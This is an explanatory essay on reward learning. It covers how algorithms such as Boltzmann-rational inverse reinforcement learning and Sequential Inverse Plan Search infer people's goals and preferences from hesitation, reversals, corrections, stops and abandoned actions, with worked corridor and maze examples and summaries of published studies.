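# Hesitation, reversal and abandoned actions as evidence about human preferences

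## How can a machine infer what someone wants from what they do?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from how they behave, so that a machine can act on it. In one long-established form, inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and an algorithm searches for goals that would explain the demonstration. In another, a person picks the better of two results; chatbot developers use such comparisons in training. Both forms usually learn from finished choices. People also pause, turn back, overrule a helper, quit halfway and decline to choose, and those acts may also be evidence of what they want.

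*Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an AI assistant that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. A traveller using such an assistant might show the full range of these behaviours. She goes back and forth between two hotels for two minutes before taking one. This is *hesitation*, a delay or wavering before or during a choice that she eventually makes. The next morning she cancels and takes the other hotel, which is a *reversal* because she undoes or contradicts her own earlier choice. She may also make an *intervention* in the assistant's ongoing behaviour. Changing the night flight it has started to book to a morning one is a *correction*, which redirects that behaviour. Halting it when it is about to charge the wrong card is a *stop*, which ends the behaviour. If she closes the laptop with the flight paid for and no hotel, that is *abandonment*, leaving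 a course of action before it reaches its apparent goal. If she answers "not now" to a choice of guided tours, that is *deferral*, postponing or declining a choice between the options offered.

### Rewards, trajectories and updating

Researchers represent what a person wants as numbers so that a machine can compute with it. A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions over time, such as searching for flights, picking the nine o'clock departure and paying. A *reward function* is a rule that gives every trajectory a number, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. A traveller's reward function might add points for a direct flight and subtract some for every euro spent. Nobody can observe this function, and she need not have one in her head. It represents what she wants, and the machine has to find which of many candidate functions fits her behaviour.

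Bayesian updating is the usual way to do this. The system begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate before it has any evidence, and revises those probabilities after each observation:

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A candidate reward function becomes more probable if it made the observed behaviour likely, and less probable if it made that behaviour unlikely. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits the Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, and lists among its advantages that it can use partial demonstrations, disconnected steps and imperfect performances. The mathematics therefore doesn't require a finished act. Any act is evidence if some candidate reward functions make it more probable than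 others do, but even a dramatic act is not evidence if they all make it equally probable.

### A choice set, a grounding and a human model

The hard part is working out the probability of the behaviour given a reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argued that this can be computed in the same way for many kinds of human behaviour. Their method treats whatever the person did as a choice, and requires specifying the options she chose from, the trajectories her choice corresponds to, and how reliably she picks what she wants.

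The *choice set* is the set of options the person is assumed to have chosen from, whether or not anyone listed them. In a comparison, it is the two results on the screen. In a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have shown, which is too many to list. According to Jeon and colleagues, an unlisted set lets the person search a vast space for the machine, but the designer has to guess what is in it.

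A machine can misread what someone wants if it is wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller pack nearby. A robot that counts both packs as options will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, on small grids with lava to avoid, a wrong choice set often did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every category of error tested. The harm was concentrated in one category, where the assumed set included an excellent option the person did not have and left out options she did have. In the worst of these cases, her best available act looked like the worst act possible, and the system inferred the opposite of what she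 wanted. An assistant takes the same kind of risk if it shows a traveller five hotels and then treats four hundred as rejected.

*Grounding* is the rule that translates a human act into the machine behaviour it brings about. Reward functions score trajectories, so they can't score a sentence or a button press without this translation. Jeon and colleagues ground the instruction "avoid the rug" in all the routes that miss the rug, and a press of the off switch in the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. Some acts have several plausible groundings. For example, "not that one", said of a hotel, could mean a different hotel, a different neighbourhood or different dates.

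The last ingredient is the *human model*, the assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. If a machine's model assumed that people never make mistakes, the machine would interpret every mis-tap as a deliberate choice.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, applied this recipe to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops to see how far each kind of feedback narrows the set of possible rewards. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, in a small simulated world, demonstrations narrowed the set most, because each one implies that the person passed over many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. Emergency stops came last in both cases, since a single stop yields only one comparison about one trajectory. The analysis assumes that the person behaves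 as the model predicts, so if anything it overstates how informative all four kinds of feedback are.

### The Boltzmann-rational choice rule

The most common human model is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical physics. The person chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

P(choosing c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over every option in the choice set

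Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. Suppose a direct flight is worth 1 more to the traveller than a flight with a stopover, and β is 1. With two options the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), so she takes the direct flight 73% of the time. She picks at random when β is 0 and takes the direct flight 95% of the time when β is 3. As β grows, that share approaches 100%.

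To learn her preferences, the system works backwards from her choices using the same numbers. Suppose it starts with two equally likely candidates, one that puts the direct flight ahead by 1 and one that puts the stopover ahead by 1. At β = 1, seeing her book the direct flight once raises the probability of the first candidate from 50% to 73%, and a second such booking raises it to 88%. At β = 5, the first booking alone would raise it to 99%. β therefore determines how much the system learns from a single act, and setting it too high makes the system too confident on little evidence.

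Wavering between two options is hard to interpret because only the product of β and the reward difference affects the choice probabilities. A traveller who picks the direct flight 73% of the time may prefer it slightly and choose fairly carefully (a reward difference of 1, β = 1), or prefer it twice as much and choose half as reliably (a difference of 2, β = 0.5). The system cannot tell which is true from her choices between those two flights.

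Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula as the least committal distribution for someone who settles, on average, for a choice within some fixed distance of the best. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that it is convenient but object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains, which random noise does not capture. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, raise a related objection to how language models are trained on human comparisons, where the Boltzmann model is still standard and usually has one fixed β, as though every judgement were equally trustworthy. They lowered β for judgements that a separate language model flagged as probably biased, and the models they trained chose biased answers less often.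 Their training data paired correct answers with biased ones and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, so the bias was heavy and artificial, but the experiment does show that β can vary from one act to the next.

### One behaviour, several causes

A sales log can look the same whether a shopper changed their mind or had a card declined. Baymard's *Cart Abandonment Rate* (2026), from a firm that researches the usability of shopping sites, averages 50 studies and finds that online shoppers abandon about 70% of carts. Asked why they had ever abandoned one, 42% of US online shoppers said they were just browsing or not ready to buy. With that answer excluded, 40% named extra costs such as shipping, 17% a long or complicated checkout, 17% a site that crashed or showed errors, and 10% a declined card, while 7% did not know. These answers rely on memory, and many people gave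 more than one reason. In Travelport's *Traveler Confidence Survey*, which the travel-technology company commissioned, 46% of 1,000 US consumers said they had given up on a booking because it became too complicated or slow.

The table shows how eight possible causes could explain the traveller's behaviours, which are grouped in pairs to save space. The last column gives the update each cause would justify.

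| Cause | Hesitation or deferral | Reversal or correction | Stop or abandonment | What to conclude about her wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | Two hotels seem almost equally good | She swaps one for the other over a trifle | The trip barely beats staying home | The rewards lie close together |
| Missing information | She is waiting to see the baggage fee | The fee appears and she changes flights | She leaves to check a visa rule | Give more weight to what she does once she knows |
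| Planning error | She cannot make the connections fit | She had booked the wrong night | She paid for a hotel before finding that the flights were full | The goal stands; the earlier step was a mistake |
| Cost of acting | She puts off a long form | She returns to the preselected room because changing it takes six screens | She quits at a tedious checkout | The gain did not cover the effort; she may still want the result |
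| Outside interruption | The phone rings | A child taps "back" | The site crashes | Nothing |
| Changed circumstances | Her employer has not confirmed her leave | Her meeting moves and so do her dates | The conference is off | Keep the reward function, revise the facts |
| Changed preference | She is going off beach holidays | She swaps the coast for the mountains | She no longer wants to travel | Older choices count for less |
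| No ranking at all | She cannot weigh a family visit against a first trip to Japan | She picks one, then the other, on no settled ground | She gives up choosing | Do not invent a ranking |

How much an abandoned booking reveals depends on how often sessions end for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. Suppose the traveller quits at the payment page, and the system considers two candidates equally likely: finishing is better than quitting by 2, or worse by 2. At β = 1, quitting has a probability of 12% under the first and 88% under the second, so the probability that she does not want the booking rises from 50% to 88%. Now suppose that half of all sessions end at that page whatever the person wants, because the site fails or the bank refuses the card. Quitting then has a probability of 56% under the first candidate and 94% under the second, so the probability that she does not want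 the booking rises only to 63%. If the log shows that the bank refused her card, the estimate should stay at 50%.

Deferral can mean postponing a choice or refusing all the options, and the two have different causes. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, Berens and Funke (2020) gave 312 people eight scenarios from student life and let them choose, postpone the choice or refuse both options. Refusal depended only on the situation, mainly on how attractive the options were. Postponement was associated with time pressure, the difficulty of the selection and the person's general indecisiveness. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the results suggest that refusal is better evidence of what someone thinks of the options, because postponement may reflect their indecisiveness as much as the choice they face.

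Missing information and changed preference are harder to tell apart because people also lack information about themselves. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants with simulated users, includes preferences that a person forms only partway through the interaction. In one example, a traveller learns that a fare includes a checked bag and realises that she needs one, which no earlier question could have revealed. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026), an economics paper, adds that what people learn about their tastes depends on which combinations of things they have experienced. Someone who has only ever had breakfast included with a sea view cannot easily say which of the two she enjoyed. The plain Boltzmann rule does not account for this kind of discovery. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the rule describes a failure to act perfectly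 on a reward and is not itself a model of learning. In the paper's alternative, the person acts on an estimate of her own reward that approaches the truth over time. Her early bookings are then worse evidence of what she wants than her late ones, even if her underlying preferences never changed.

The cause also affects what an assistant should do next. In *Vision*, a position paper on home assistants, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out that the same predicted preference can call for different responses. If the prediction rests mostly on other people's habits, asking the person is worth the interruption. If a long record shows that the person's choices vary, the assistant might take a likely action that is easy to undo. If the person has no fixed preference between two options, further questions may never produce one, so An and colleagues suggest that the assistant rotate among the options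 the person accepts.

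## What does the Boltzmann-rational model make of a false start?

A woman in a long corridor takes two steps to the left, pauses, then turns round and takes two steps back. She may be heading for goal A at the left end or goal B at the right end. An assistive system has to infer which from her four steps and the pause, so that it can open the correct door.

Suppose she receives a reward of −1 for every moment in the corridor, whether she walks or stands, and β is 1. At each moment she can step toward her goal, stay, or step away from it. Compared with stepping toward the goal, staying adds one moment to her trip and stepping away adds two, because she must also undo the step. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives the three actions weights of exp(0) = 1, exp(−1) = 0.368 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

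| Her move | Probability if she wants A | Probability if she wants B | Effect on the odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.665 | 0.090 | multiplied by e², about 7.4 |
| Stay | 0.245 | 0.245 | none |
| Step right | 0.090 | 0.665 | divided by e² |

The probability of A starts at 50%. Her first step left raises it to 88%, and her second to 98%. The pause doesn't change it, since a pause is equally likely under both goals. Her first step back lowers it to 88%, and her second to 50%.

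The order of her moves makes no difference. The system would also have ended at 50% if she had gone left, right, left, right and then paused, or if she had stood still for all five moments. The model gives each of these sequences the same probability, about 0.0009, whichever goal she has. With β fixed, only her net movement counts as evidence of her goal, and the model treats the turn and the pause as noise.

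Someone watching her might suspect that she set out for A and changed her mind. The model cannot represent this because it assumes she has one goal throughout, so her steps to the left can only be progress toward A or mistakes on the way to B. The length of her pause doesn't affect the odds either. To take it into account, the system would need a model of how a choice unfolds over time, such as the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold.

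### Where the rule comes from

The rule is older than reward learning. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons, and in 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a version for any number of options. Luce gave each option a positive strength and made the chance of choosing it equal to its share of the total strength. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Boltzmann formula follows if that strength is an exponential function of reward.

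In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reached the same formula while working on a different problem, learning taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average behaviour, such as how many miles of interstate they drove and how many left turns they made. They chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one that still matches those averages. In that distribution, a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

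Jeon and colleagues use the same principle to derive the model from the assumption that a person settles for a good enough option, which Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Each value of ε, the average amount by which her choices fall short of the best, corresponds to exactly one β. In the corridor, someone who moves at random wastes one moment per move on average, so ε = 1 corresponds to β = 0. At β = 1 the waste is 0.42 moments per move, and β grows without limit as the waste approaches zero. A person who wastes more than a random mover gets a negative β.

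This is a good argument for the rule when the average shortfall is all that anyone knows about a person's errors, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way. If a designer also knows that people often turn back because they have forgotten their keys, the same principle would yield a different distribution.

### Scoring single actions or whole trajectories

The corridor calculation scores one action at a time, by the best total she could still achieve after taking it. Ziebart and colleagues score whole trajectories instead, which can give different probabilities. In their example, three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch. Scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Scoring actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the second, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The drivers' preferences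 are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from where the junctions are.

The gap between the two models was small on real trips. Ziebart and colleagues used data from over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and tested the models on 7,403 trips not used in training. On average, the whole-trajectory model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for simply predicting the fastest route.

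Scoring whole trajectories can also fail when a person may dither indefinitely. In a long corridor with β = 1, each extra moment roughly triples the number of possible trajectories, but its penalty divides the weight of each by only 2.718. The long, wandering trajectories therefore outweigh the direct ones, the sum of the weights grows without limit, and the formula gives no probabilities. A time limit solves this, as does a β above about 1.1. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum can diverge, but add that it must converge for the reward weights that best fit a set of finished trips.

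Scoring trajectories doesn't make the turn informative either. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, give a formula for inferring a goal from a partly completed path:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − cheapest cost from here to the goal) ÷ exp(−cheapest cost from the start to the goal)

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels. The remaining terms depend only on where the person started and where she is now, so if she is two steps to the left of her starting point in the corridor, the probability of A is again 98%.

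Human observers don't always reason like this. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people the first half of a simulated robot's path toward one of two objects. Those who saw a wildly exaggerated path believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one. A system that considers only two goals cannot infer that the robot is heading for neither, however strange the path.

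### When the system also has to infer β

A false start does change what the system infers if β is uncertain. Suppose the system starts by giving equal probability to β = 1 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that the woman moves at random. She is now two steps to the left of where she began. If she walked straight there, the probability that β is 1 rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability of A is 82%. If she took two steps left, two back and two left again, the probability that β is 1 falls to 37%, and the probability of A is only 68%. With β fixed at 1, the probability of A would be 98% after either walk.

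Wavering therefore weakens every other inference that relies on the same β. If the system is also estimating from her route how much she dislikes stairs, that estimate should now be less certain too. But the system still cannot distinguish a reversal from a pause. Two steps left and four moments of standing still would have produced the same 37% and 68%, because the calculation depends only on how much time she wasted.

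Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this effect to keep a small drone away from pedestrians. Their system updates its estimate of β after every step a pedestrian takes. While she walks straight to a known goal, β stays high and the predictions of her next position stay narrow. When she swerves, β falls and the predictions spread out, so the drone leaves more room. The system also gradually reduces the weight of older observations, so a recent swerve matters more than an old one.

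Fisac and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, comparing it with versions that kept β fixed at a high or a low value. When walkers went around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, both fixed versions came closer to them than the adaptive version, which almost always kept a safe distance and also reached its destination sooner. When walkers headed for a goal that wasn't on the drone's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same kind of update to decide how wide a range of human movements a robot should guard against.

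Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" rather than rationality, and I think the corridor shows why that is the better name.

The walkers who avoided the spill were behaving sensibly, and β fell because the drone had no information about the spill. A low β shows that the model fits someone's behaviour poorly, but the reason could be a hidden obstacle, a goal missing from the model or a careless walker.

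### Defects and proposed repairs

The model's predictions depend on how the designer counts the options. Suppose the designer replaces "stay" in the corridor with "stand", "look around" and "check phone", each taking one moment. The predicted share of moments spent pausing rises from 24% to 49%, though nothing about the woman has changed. Pauses then look less like errors, so a system that infers β will lower its estimate less when she hesitates.

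Bobu and colleagues tested this defect on 77 people, who chose between routes round an obstacle on a grid. Among participants offered one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann rule predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. Their proposed repair, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is, so that near-duplicates share their probability. LESS predicted 47.5%, which was closer to the observed 41%.

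The Boltzmann rule did better than LESS in part of a further experiment, in which 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The researchers checked how much each method's inferred preferences changed with the sample of alternative trajectories. LESS was usually steadier with one demonstration and a small sample, but the Boltzmann rule was steadier when all 12 people's demonstrations were pooled.

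The model also wrongly treats errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days running. If the system already knows her reward function, her past actions cannot affect its predictions, so the Boltzmann rule still predicts the shorter route on day five. Likewise, if a woman always steps left to check a noticeboard before going to B, the model would treat each morning's detour as a new set of mistakes.

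Laidlaw and Dragan modified the model by applying the exponential rule to *policies*, which are complete habits of action, instead of to trajectories. Observing a person's actions then reveals her habits. They tested the modified model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The modified model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing, and it adapted within a game lasting under three minutes. However, Laidlaw and Dragan knew the players' reward function, and they left it to later work to show that the modified model also helps to infer an unknown one.

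Other proposals let the errors vary with the place or the person. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes a separate β for each situation, so that a false start at a confusing junction would count as weaker evidence than one in an empty corridor, but did not run the main experiments. Lerner also notes that people who improve during data collection violate the assumption that their attempts are independent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models each person as acting on their own distorted version of a shared reward function, so one person's mistakes can be consistently biased in one direction.

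A more ambitious approach is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) shows that this still requires assuming people are close to optimal. Without that assumption, their behaviour would also fit someone with the opposite preferences who pursues them perfectly. None of these repairs represents the effort of planning, which *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes as a major source of backtracking and failed plans.

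### Why researchers keep the model

The Boltzmann rule is easy to compute and needs little data. The corridor example takes a few lines of arithmetic, whereas Laidlaw and Dragan had to train neural networks to approximate their distribution over policies. The rule also lets designers handle different kinds of feedback in the same way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses the framework of Jeon and colleagues to describe six kinds, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

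The best evidence for keeping it comes from Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They first asked people for feedback on a reward function that the researchers already knew, then chose the β that best explained the answers. In the corridor, this would mean telling the woman which door to use and counting her false starts. Learning with the fitted β beat learning with a default of 1 when feedback was noisy, and fitting β helped even when the errors were systematic, which violated the model's assumptions. Fitting β also changed which feedback was worth requesting, because comparisons became more informative than demonstrations when people acted very suboptimally.

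Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the woman wants B and her true β is 1, so her first step goes left 9% of the time. After a step left, a system that assumes β = 5 would assign a probability of more than 99.99% to her wanting A, while one that assumes β = 0.2 would assign 60%. Her step back cancels the error in both cases, but the system that assumes β = 5 may already have opened the wrong door.

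## What does an unfinished or retraced course of action reveal about the goal?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. They suggest three explanations. She may be moving erratically toward her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. The Boltzmann rule in the corridor could only treat her turn as erratic movement.

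Baker and colleagues describe goal inference as *inverse planning*. The observer works out how a sensible planner would act for each goal the person might have, then uses Bayesian updating to reason back from the actions to the goal. A path is informative only when compared with the routes the person passed up. Walking round a solid wall reveals little, but if the wall has a gap that leads straight to goal B, walking round it is evidence against B.

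Baker and colleagues compared four models, each with a different assumption about people's goals. In one experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had "in mind" at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and people's average ratings.

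| Assumption | Judging as the dot moves | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The goal may change after any move | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 |

When people judged the dot's goal as it moved, the models' predictions agreed on most trials, and most of the differences came from a small group of paths. On one of these paths, the dot went round the wall instead of through a gap that offered a shorter way to B, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the dot then turned toward B, they switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely, because it gave the earlier steps as much weight as the turn. The model based only on the last move got the ending right but missed the earlier evidence for A. In the hindsight task,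 both models with one fixed goal did badly overall, because each gave the same answer for every point along a path, while people's answers changed from point to point.

If goals can change, the order of a person's moves matters. Suppose the woman in the corridor had a 10% chance of switching goals between moves. After her two steps left, pause and two steps right, the probability that she now wants B would be 92%, compared with 50% under the fixed-goal model. Without the pause, it would be 89%, because she would have one fewer chance to change her mind.

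These correlations show how people interpret a path, not whether they interpret it correctly. People were also readier to see a change of mind when they judged in hindsight. The best-fitting chance of a goal change was then 65% per move, compared with 25% when they judged as they watched. Baker and colleagues suggest that the hindsight task may itself have encouraged people to look for changes.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

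Someone who turns back may still have the same goal. A commuter who goes home for her keys, for example, still wants to get to work. In their 2020 paper on goal inference, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) to handle cases like this. One of their test problems is a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, where each key works only once.

The method models the player as someone who plans only part of the way. She searches by imagining positions she could reach, and usually explores the most promising:

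P(exploring a position) ∝ exp(−(cost of getting there + estimated cost from there to the gem) ÷ γ)

The number γ sets how erratic her search is. The length of her search is also limited, and the limit varies at random. In the main tests, she had a 5% chance of tiring after each position she considered and stopped the second time she tired, which allows about 38 positions on average. She then carries out whatever partial plan she has, and searches again only when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

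The observer uses this model to keep a running set of guesses:

1. Draw many hypotheses, each pairing a gem with the beginning of a plan. Ten per gem were enough in the main tests.
2. When the player moves, extend any hypothesised plan that has run out, using the same limited search.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by how probable it made the observed position. The total weight on each gem, as a share of all the weight, is the probability that she wants it.
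4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, copy those and discard weak ones. The observer can also propose a gem near the player's current position, or a new plan from the point where a hypothesis stopped matching her path. This can bring back a gem that the observer had ruled out.

In one maze, the player wants the blue gem, which requires two keys, but she sets off with only one and has to go back for the second. SIPS rates the yellow gem as most likely when she picks up the first key, then switches to blue when she goes back. The Boltzmann baseline still gives yellow a high probability because it treats undoing earlier moves as ordinary noise.

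SIPS can explain the whole detour as the result of one mistake. Suppose a player walks four steps past a key she needs. If each step were a separate error with a probability of 9%, as in the corridor, the probability of all four would be about 1 in 15,000. But if she stopped planning before she realised she needed the key, that one lapse explains all four steps. Her return for the key is then evidence that she planned too little and still wants the gem.

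Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer goals from ten paths, six of which contained mistakes or failures. The participants' average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the inferences from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from the Boltzmann baseline.

The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing half the path, and its average computing time per step. One version of the baseline received the whole path in advance to help it plan. That version can't be used for live inference, but it separates the baseline's accuracy from its computing problems.

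| Problem | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, given the path in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 56%, 2.6 s | 42%, 0.2 s | 44%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 60%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 84%, 4.2 s | 49%, 64 s | 80%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on servers (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The ordinary baseline did no better than chance on the gems and the servers because it could not finish working out the best action from every possible position. Much of SIPS's advantage is therefore computational. When the baseline was given the path in advance, it came close to SIPS on the blocks and beat it on the servers. In the tiny taxi world, even the ordinary baseline was more accurate than SIPS after three quarters of the path, by 92% to 67%.

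SIPS also had an advantage in these tests because its own planning model generated the imperfect paths. Given the first three quarters of each path from five human players, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the blocks.

### How people interpret mistaken plans

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this account against more human judgements. They extended the planning model so that the player could also make slips, such as taking an unintended step. Their first experiment used 16 paths through the gem maze, in four groups: optimal paths, plans that failed irreversibly, false steps that the player soon corrected, and short-sighted plans that forced her to go back for a key. The analysis covered 18 people, who picked the gem or gems most likely to be her goal at several points along each path.

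The full model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with people's average judgements, higher than any of the alternatives. It also fitted best on both groups of mistaken plans, where the Boltzmann model and a reduced model with slips but unlimited planning did much worse. On paths where the only mistakes were slips, those two did slightly better than the full model, while a reduced model with limited planning but no slips did badly. The Boltzmann model needed a β of 0.125, the lowest value tried, to fit people's judgements at all, and that value makes the player's moves close to random.

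In one of the failed plans, the player uses her only key on the first of two doors between her and the red gem, and gets stuck at the second. People identified red as her goal as soon as she opened the first door, although they could see she would never reach it. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red and raised the probability of yellow, the only gem she could still reach without a key.

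The length of a detour can help distinguish a slip from a bad plan. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, she may just have taken that step by accident, but if she reaches the bus stop first, she probably planned badly. In their second experiment, 27 people watched a player spell words with blocks. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the mistaken plans, probably because the detours were short, with only one or two moves to undo.

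That experiment also included mistaken goals. When the player stacked "paer", people inferred that she meant "pear". The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model, which here also allows for mistaken goals, produced inferences that correlated at 0.86 with people's judgements overall.

### Later models of limited planning

SIPS requires a list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the list with short computer programs, which can describe subgoals, their order and physical constraints. It rates each program by how well the demonstration can be explained as the actions of a planner with limited abilities following that program.

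Other researchers infer the limits themselves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovered the attentional biases of simulated drivers from 80 trajectories each, but assumed that the drivers' reward function was known. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses environments by how much a person's behaviour in them is expected to reveal about how they plan. For the gem player, such an environment might be a maze in which someone who looks two steps ahead walks past the key, while someone who looks ten steps ahead picks it up.

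Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer a reward function together with how far ahead people plan, which can vary from moment to moment. They train several policies that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead, then learn which mixture best predicts people's actions in each situation. Compared with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight, this raised prediction accuracy from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway.

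Kim and colleagues inferred a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from a better account of how people plan, with little change in the account of what they want. Kim and colleagues also note that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that either is right.

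### Failed attempts

Toddlers can infer a goal from a failed attempt. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do things with objects, such as hanging a loop on a prong. The children went on to complete the actions about as often as those who had seen an adult succeed. An observer who looked only at results would wrongly conclude that the player who locked herself out of the red gem didn't want it.

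In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds readily help others achieve their goals. To check that children aren't simply fetching things, researchers can compare how they respond to an adult who drops a pen by accident and to one who throws it down on purpose. The pen lands on the floor either way, so a difference in helping must depend on what the child thinks the adult was trying to do.

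A machine can learn from failed demonstrations in the same way, but only if its model of human behavior includes failure. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many earlier plan-recognition methods assume that the goal is always achievable, so they cannot infer the goal once the person has made an irreversible mistake.

### Goals that people give up

To learn someone's preferences from an abandoned attempt, an observer has to work out why she stopped. In SIPS, the player never gives up her goal. Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model lets the agent switch goals, but the probability of switching is the same whether the old goal has become impossible or a better one has appeared.

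Suppose someone stops on her way to a blue gem. Her path so far could be the same whether the route proved too long, a door wouldn't open, a gem she prefers appeared, or her phone rang, so the evidence has to come from what changed just before she stopped and what she does next. If the route was too long, she should come back when a shortcut opens. If the door won't open, she may look for another way in. If she prefers the other gem, she should head for it. If the phone interrupted her, she should resume where she left off after the call.

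Giving up because a goal takes too much effort still reveals something about the goal's value. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but with different amounts of effort. The infants expected it to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. Similar reasoning puts an upper limit on the value of an abandoned goal. Suppose each step takes one unit of effort, and the player sets off expecting an eight-step walk but turns back on learning that 12 steps remain. The gem is then worth between 8 and 12 units of effort to her, provided she weighs effort correctly, so turning back doesn't show that she doesn't want it. If she stops because the door is impossible to open, her stopping doesn't set an upper limit.

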